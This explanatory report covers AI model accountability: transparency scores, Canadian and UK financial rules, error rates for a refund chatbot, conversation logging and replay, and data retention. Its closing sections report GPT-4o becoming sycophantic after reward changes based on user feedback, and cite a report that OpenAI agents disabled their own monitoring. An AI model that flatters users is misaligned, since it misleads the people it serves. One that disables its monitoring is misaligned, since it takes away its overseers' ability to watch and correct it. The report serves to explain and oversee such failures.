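*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored ten major developers of large models on how much they make public. It used 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company discloses the size of its model. About a third of the questions concern what goes into a model, including data, labour and computing power. The rest concern the model itself, and how the company distributes it and handles its effects.

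The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The 2025 edition added new questions and assessed some companies for the first time, so the fall does not necessarily mean that the same companies disclose less. Companies that mainly sell to other businesses, such as IBM and Writer, were considerably more open than those that mainly serve consumers. This may be because business customers are better placed to demand documents, though the index does not test this explanation. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle.

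A high score shows that a company has disclosed information, but that information may not help someone with a complaint. Scores also depend heavily on effort, since companies that prepared their own reports for the index and worked more closely with its researchers scored considerably higher. A deployer choosing between two providers could use the index to see which is more open, but not which provider's model makes fewer mistakes about refunds.

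### When a bank or insurer buys a model

Financial supervisors hold banks and insurers responsible for the models they buy, even if they can't look inside them. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) has the more detailed rules. OSFI's *Guideline E-23* (2025) applies to all federally regulated banks and insurers from 1 May 2027 and covers any model that processes data to generate results, including AI. An institution must:

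- keep an inventory of its models, including those it buys, with each one's version, approved uses and known limits
- rate how risky each model is
- have people who did not develop the model review it
- monitor it in use, including when a supplier updates it

How explainable a model has to be depends on its purpose, how independently it acts and how it could affect customers. A chatbot that gives opening hours may therefore need much less explanation than a model that refuses loans.

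During the consultation, institutions asked what to do about suppliers that will not share enough documentation. OSFI replied, in a letter published with the guideline, that each institution must make sure it gets adequate documentation. It also refused to lower its expectations for "black box" models or to allow a general grace period in which institutions could use a supplier's update before checking it. Institutions may make exceptions only for limited, specific uses. If a supplier keeps its techniques or data secret, the institution should have controls to assess whether the product gives appropriate responses.

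*OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23* (2025), by the law firm Torys, notes that many AI suppliers may not yet have the governance, validation and reporting needed to meet these demands. A large bank can refuse to buy from such a supplier or negotiate for better documents, but a small insurer may have to either limit what the model does or not use it.

OSFI's guideline mainly protects institutions from losses, so it defines model risk as the risk of an adverse financial impact. A chatbot that wrongly refuses refunds saves its owner money unless customers notice, so an institution that looked only at its own losses might underrate the chatbot's risk. However, OSFI also counts harm to the institution's reputation and lists effects on customers among the factors in a model's risk rating.

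The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has chosen to publish examples of good and poor practice instead of new rules for AI. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October and last updated on 1 December, draws these examples from the regulator's supervision, contacts with industry and testing programmes. *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel, lists three main topics: duties to customers, especially vulnerable ones; governance and accountability; and keeping services running when something fails. Firms had found it difficult to work out how existing rules apply to AI, and a parliamentary committee had recommended practical guidance by the end of 2026.

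The FCA also sees a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers, according to O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*. MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* reports that the regulator calls it a "challenge" for firms to assess whether a supplier's use of AI fits their own approach to risk. Rundle (2026), in *AI exposes senior management accountability gap*, a lawyer's opinion piece published before the December update, complains that the examples reveal little about what the FCA expects.

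The law firm WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), written before the examples came out, warns that the FCA may take action against firms that cannot produce evidence of testing or overseeing the models they buy, and against firms whose models run on outdated data. By this reading, an insurer whose chatbot used an old policy page could not dismiss this as a technical fault. It also could not defend itself with the provider's system card, which would contain no evidence about the insurer's own pages.

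### From an error rate to one refusal

Even if the internet company receives a test result showing that the model gets 2% of policy questions wrong, it cannot tell the refused customer that there is a 98% chance her refusal was correct. That chance also depends on what share of the customers who ask for a refund are entitled to one.

Let e be the error rate and b the share of customers who are entitled to a refund. If the model is equally likely to make a mistake with either kind of customer, then:

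chance that a refusal is wrong = e × b / [e × b + (1 − e) × (1 − b)]

The top of the fraction is the share of all requests that end in a wrong refusal, and the bottom is the share that end in any refusal. For 1,000 requests and an error rate of 2%, the formula gives:

| Customers entitled to a refund | Wrong refusals | Correct refusals | Share of refusals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 882 | 0.2% |
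| 50% | 10 | 490 | 2% |
| 90% | 18 | 98 | 16% |

If most people who ask are entitled to the money, a refusal is therefore much more suspicious than the error rate suggests.

Even 16% would be far too low for this customer, because the chatbot's mistakes are concentrated in cases like hers. Suppose the chatbot answers 10,000 policy questions in a month and gets 200 (2%) wrong. Suppose also that 200 of the 10,000 questions came from customers who cancelled after 15 to 30 days and used the word "cancelled", so that the search fetched the old page. The chatbot wrongly refused 180 of these customers (90%) and made only 20 mistakes in the other 9,800 answers (about 0.2%). All three rates are correct, but only the 90% rate describes customers like her. The company needs a record of her conversation to know that she belongs to this group.

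The provider's 2% may not apply to the internet company's chatbot. Liu and colleagues found that models made far more mistakes when a request involved several company policies than when it involved one, so a provider that tested only single policies would report too low an error rate. The material a deployer adds to the input can matter even more. Ahmed and colleagues found that one outdated document could turn most of GPT-5.5's correct medical answers into wrong ones. A system card could accurately report how a model performs without such a document while a deployer's customers got wrong answers.

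The company can find out more by testing its own chatbot with its real system prompt and policy pages. Staff could use the current policy to write correct answers to 300 typical questions, then count how many the chatbot gets wrong. If it got six wrong, the best estimate of its error rate would be 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 4%.

The pattern in the six mistakes would be more informative than their number. With the invented figures above, about five would be refusals of customers who cancelled after 15 to 30 days. A manager who saw only the rate might accept it and keep the chatbot running, but an engineer who read the six answers would notice the 14-day limit in five of them and find the old page. Staff would have to write the correct answers from the new policy, because if they used the page the chatbot had retrieved, they would mark all five refusals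 as correct.

### Why regulators need rates

Unlike the customer, a regulator usually has to decide which companies to inspect, whether a system may stay in use and whether a repair has worked. For these decisions, an error rate is often more useful than an explanation of one case. Suppose one company's chatbot gets 2% of policy questions wrong and another's gets 6%. If each answers a million questions a year, the first gives 20,000 wrong answers and the second gives 60,000. Either chatbot could have refused this customer, so even a perfect account of her refusal would not show which company's chatbot is worse. If the regulator put 500 policy questions to each, it could expect about 10 mistakes from the first and 30 from the second. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large between two equally accurate chatbots.

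Discrimination is another example, because comparing refusal rates across groups can reveal it even when every refused applicant gets a true reason. For a similar reason, Mitchell and colleagues wanted error rates reported separately for each group.

However, the rates have to come from the system that customers use. A provider's figures are not a substitute, because they leave out the deployer's policy pages, instructions and software. The deployer's figures are better, but a company that chooses its own test questions can choose easy ones. A regulator could write some of the questions itself and keep them secret until the test. It should also ask for the results by type of request, since an overall 2% would hide the 180 wrongly refused customers.

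A rate can also help individual customers if it describes a narrow enough group. If a test shows that nine in ten customers who cancelled after 15 to 30 days and wrote "cancelled" got a wrong refusal, the company has good reason to review every refusal in that group, and it does not need to explain each one separately.

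## Reconstructing a single conversation from records

Error rates and system cards describe how a chatbot behaves in general. To find out why it refused one customer €60, the internet company needs a record of her conversation. If the record is complete, an employee can find the outdated page in minutes without understanding how language models work.

### What to keep

The record should contain everything that could have affected the reply. For the refused refund, with some invented details, it looks like this:

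| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model version | The provider's exact name for the version, with its date |
| System prompt | The full text, including the instruction to make no exceptions |
| Retrieved passages | The text of "Cancelling your order", with its 14-day limit, and the ranking of the search results |
| Tool calls | One call, which looked up the order and returned the dates and the €60 payment |
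| Sampling settings | A temperature of 1 |
| Transcript | Every message as the customer saw it, with the time |
| Filters | One check for abusive language, which changed nothing |

Filters are programs that block or rewrite messages on their way to the model or back to the customer. The company should save the text of each retrieved page, not just a link, because the page may later change or disappear. The system prompt is the same for thousands of conversations, so the company can store each version once and put only the version number in each record. The company usually cannot save the raw reasoning text, because the provider does not release it.

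According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, current logs typically cover inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. If a company counts only the customer's message as the input, the log will contain neither the system prompt nor the old page.

Some providers publish the system prompts of their own chat apps, as Anthropic began doing for its Claude apps in 2024. The internet company still needs its own records, because its chatbot runs on a system prompt that the company wrote.

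### Finding the old page

Suppose the customer complains, and an employee with no technical training opens the record. She reads that the customer asked for the set-up fee back and that the chatbot refused. The order record shows a cancellation after 20 days, and the page the chatbot retrieved allows 14. She looks up the current policy, which allows 30. She refunds the €60, has the old page deleted and searches the other records for that page to find other customers who may have received a wrong answer.

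The record proves that the page was in the input, but not that it caused the refusal. The employee does not need to wait for engineers to test the cause before she pays.

A record is less useful for explaining a wrong answer when every document in it is correct. If the input had contained the new page and the chatbot had still refused, the employee could see that the model had misapplied the policy, but not why.

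### When part of the record is missing

Each missing item leaves a different question open:

| Missing item | Question that nobody can answer |
|---|---|
| Model version | Has the provider changed the model since the refusal? |
| System prompt | Did the company forbid exceptions at the time? |
| Retrieved passages | Which policy did the model's input contain? |
| Tool calls | Did the model get the right dates, and did it try to pay? |
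| Sampling settings | How much could chance have affected the reply? |
| Transcript | What did the customer ask, and what answer did she get? |
| Filters | Did the model write the refusal that the customer read? |

The retrieved passages are the most damaging record to lose here. If someone has since deleted the old page, an employee who repeats the search will find the 30-day page and see the chatbot give the right answer. She may conclude that the customer misunderstood.

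Without a record of the tool calls, the company could repair the wrong thing. The model might have called the refund tool, received an error and replied that the customer could not have the money. That refusal would read much the same as one caused by a fault in the model, but the fault would be in the payment software. Similarly, a filter that blocks all promises of money might replace a correct reply with a standard refusal, and the engineers would then look for a fault in the model.

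A company without a transcript has to rely on the customer's copy. A screenshot was enough to decide *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, but it could not show where the chatbot's false answer came from.

### Why a replay can give a different answer

Engineers with a full record can replay the conversation by sending the same input to the model again, but they may get a different answer because of random sampling. The refund request ends in a refund one time in ten, so an engineer who replayed it once and got a refund might wrongly conclude that the chatbot was working properly.

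The provider may also have changed the model without changing its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. A record that contains only the name "GPT-4o" does not identify the version. Providers often let deployers request a fixed, dated version, but they eventually retire it, and the deployer can then no longer replay the conversation. A company that runs an open model can avoid this by keeping its own copy.

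Even with the same model and no random sampling, rounding can change the reply. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by an AI company in September 2025, gives this example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to register beside 10²⁰, so it disappears.

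A customer's answer can depend on how busy the provider's server was. The server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the chips divide up the additions, and therefore how they round. If two possible next tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one the software picks, and the rest of the text may then change too.

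Thinking Machines points out that the programs that run language models normally avoid the cause engineers had commonly blamed. Chips do many calculations at the same time, and if they added each result as soon as it was ready, the order of addition would vary from run to run. But repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gives exactly the same result every time, and the results differ only when the batch changes.

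To measure the effect, the company gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0, a setting that makes the software always pick the highest-scoring token. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

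Thinking Machines then rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This made the model slower; in a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. Different chips or software versions can still give different results. A deployer that rents its model also cannot apply the fix itself.

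Both birthplaces are correct, and the experiment did not measure how often rounding changes the substance of an answer. The risk may be greater for models that write reasoning text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that small rounding differences in early tokens can change the reasoning such models write and affect their accuracy. The number and type of chips also affected the results.

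Removing randomness from the chatbot's replies would make the refund case easier to investigate, but the refusal would still be wrong. With the old page in its input, the chatbot would then probably refuse every such customer instead of nine in ten.

### Counting the answers

Since a single replay proves little, engineers can run the recorded request many times and count the refusals. This shows how often the chatbot gives that answer and which changes to the input affect the rate, rather than why it gave the answer once. In the invented results used earlier for attribution scores, the chatbot refused in 90% of runs with the full input, 80% without the instruction to make no exceptions, 20% without the old page and 2% with the new page in its place. With these rates, the company could truthfully tell the customer that its chatbot refuses requests like hers about nine times in ten when it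 has the outdated page, and hardly ever when it has the current one.

How many runs the engineers need depends on the size of the effect. If the true chance of refusal is p, the typical error of a rate measured over n runs is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a 90% chance, the typical error is 3 percentage points with 100 runs and almost 7 with 20. Removing the old page lowers the refusal rate by 70 points, far more than chance could explain. Removing the instruction lowers it by only 10 points, with a typical error of 5 points in that difference. The engineers should therefore do more runs before they conclude that the instruction contributed to the refusals.

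They also have to disconnect the refund tool before starting the runs and give the model the recorded tool results instead. Otherwise, the 100 runs with the new page would issue the customer about 98 refunds of €60.

The counts come from the model the engineers are running now, which may not be the one that refused the customer. To detect unannounced updates, the company could keep a set of test conversations with known refusal rates and run them every week. A sudden change in the rates would suggest that the provider had changed something.

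### What the law requires companies to record

The AI Act's rules on logs apply only to high-risk systems. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (the EU AI Act's *Article 12* page). Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months (activeMind.legal's *Article 19* page), and deployers must do the same (the European Commission's *Article 26* page). Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

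These duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including creditworthiness assessment. The refund chatbot is not a high-risk system, so none of the three articles will require the internet company to keep records of the chatbot's conversations.

Article 12 describes the contents of the logs in fairly general terms. The logs must record events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific entries only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These include the time of each use, the database searched and the people who verified the result. The article does not mention logging system prompts or retrieved documents for a lender's system.

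A lender could still dispute what it must record, but the purposes in Article 12 are hard to achieve without a record of the model's input. The AAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends logging each run, partly because the log helps identify inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. If a retrieved document caused such behaviour but was missing from the log, an engineer might never find the cause.

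*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs of inputs and outputs are insufficient when people and AI systems share high-risk work. Many serious failures result from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. If an employee reviews the refused instalment plan, a log might show that she clicked "confirm" after ten seconds, but not whether she had read the customer's proof of payment.

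IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reports in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that most mid-sized companies have policies on keeping data. But they often lack proof that the policies cover a particular AI system and that someone knows how to retrieve its logs.

In *GenAI*, FINRA, the body that oversees brokers in the United States, suggests but does not require more specific records. It advises firms to monitor their models, which "may include" storing prompts and outputs and tracking which model version they used and when.

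### Keeping records and deleting them

A log detailed enough to explain a refusal may also record a customer's illness, debts or a death in her family. The GDPR requires companies to collect only the personal data they need for a purpose and to delete it when they no longer need it. Customers can also ask for deletion, though a company may keep what it needs for legal claims.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has published *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) as a draft for public consultation. The draft recommends ways to limit the data used to train models. Two of these measures, filtering out certain kinds of information and replacing names with codes, would also suit chat logs. But without the names, an investigator could no longer check whether the chatbot refused people with foreign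 names more often.

The AI Act does not fully resolve the conflict, because its six-month minimum does not apply where other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. In *EU AI Act*, Fazlioglu (2026) notes "tension and inconsistency" between the Act and the GDPR. The European Commission and the EDPB have been preparing joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together, and IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that a final version could come by the end of 2026.

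Six months may also be too short for customers. If the internet company changed its refund policy in April and discovered the old page in December, six months of logs would go back only to June, and the company could not identify the customers it had refused in April and May. In CK's case, more than five years passed between the first Austrian ruling and the CJEU's judgment.

The company can reduce the conflict by storing the parts of the record separately. The system prompt, policy pages, model versions, settings and filters contain nothing about individual customers, so it can keep them for years. It could delete the conversation sooner and keep only an order number, the date, the result and the ID of the page the search returned. These are still personal data, but they reveal much less than the conversation. They would be enough to find and pay a customer who was wrongly refused, but not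 to replay her request.

### OpenAI's account of a change in GPT-4o

In April 2025, ChatGPT's GPT-4o model became sycophantic, or overly agreeable. According to OpenAI, it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had to explain a change in behaviour across millions of conversations rather than a single answer. Unlike a deployer, it had the model's parameters, training history and test results.

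OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Someone who asked ChatGPT the same question on Saturday, Monday and Wednesday could therefore have received answers from three different setups, all called GPT-4o: the new version, the new version with a different system prompt, and the old version. The company had not actively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

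The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and newer data. OpenAI trains its models partly with reward signals, scores that make highly rated replies more likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

The company's tests before the release did not prevent the problem:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
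- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it.

OpenAI later called this decision wrong and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

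The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), appeared on 29 April and stated without qualification that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second account, published three days later, was more detailed but less certain:

| Suggested cause | How firmly OpenAI stated it |
|---|---|
| Several changes acted together | An "early assessment" that each "may have played a part" |
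| The changes weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check | What the company believed |
| User feedback favoured agreeable replies | It "likely" amplified the change |
| Memory made the model more sycophantic | True in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

In the blog entry *2nd May 2025*, Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage. The second account's hedging also makes it more credible, because the evidence it describes could not separate the causes. To separate them, OpenAI could have trained versions of the model that each left out one change and compared how sycophantic they were, much as engineers remove one part of a chatbot's input at a time. The account does not mention such an experiment, which would have required repeating part of the training several times.

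Full access to a model does not guarantee an explanation. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI still had no "satisfying explanation" for some of its agents' behaviour.
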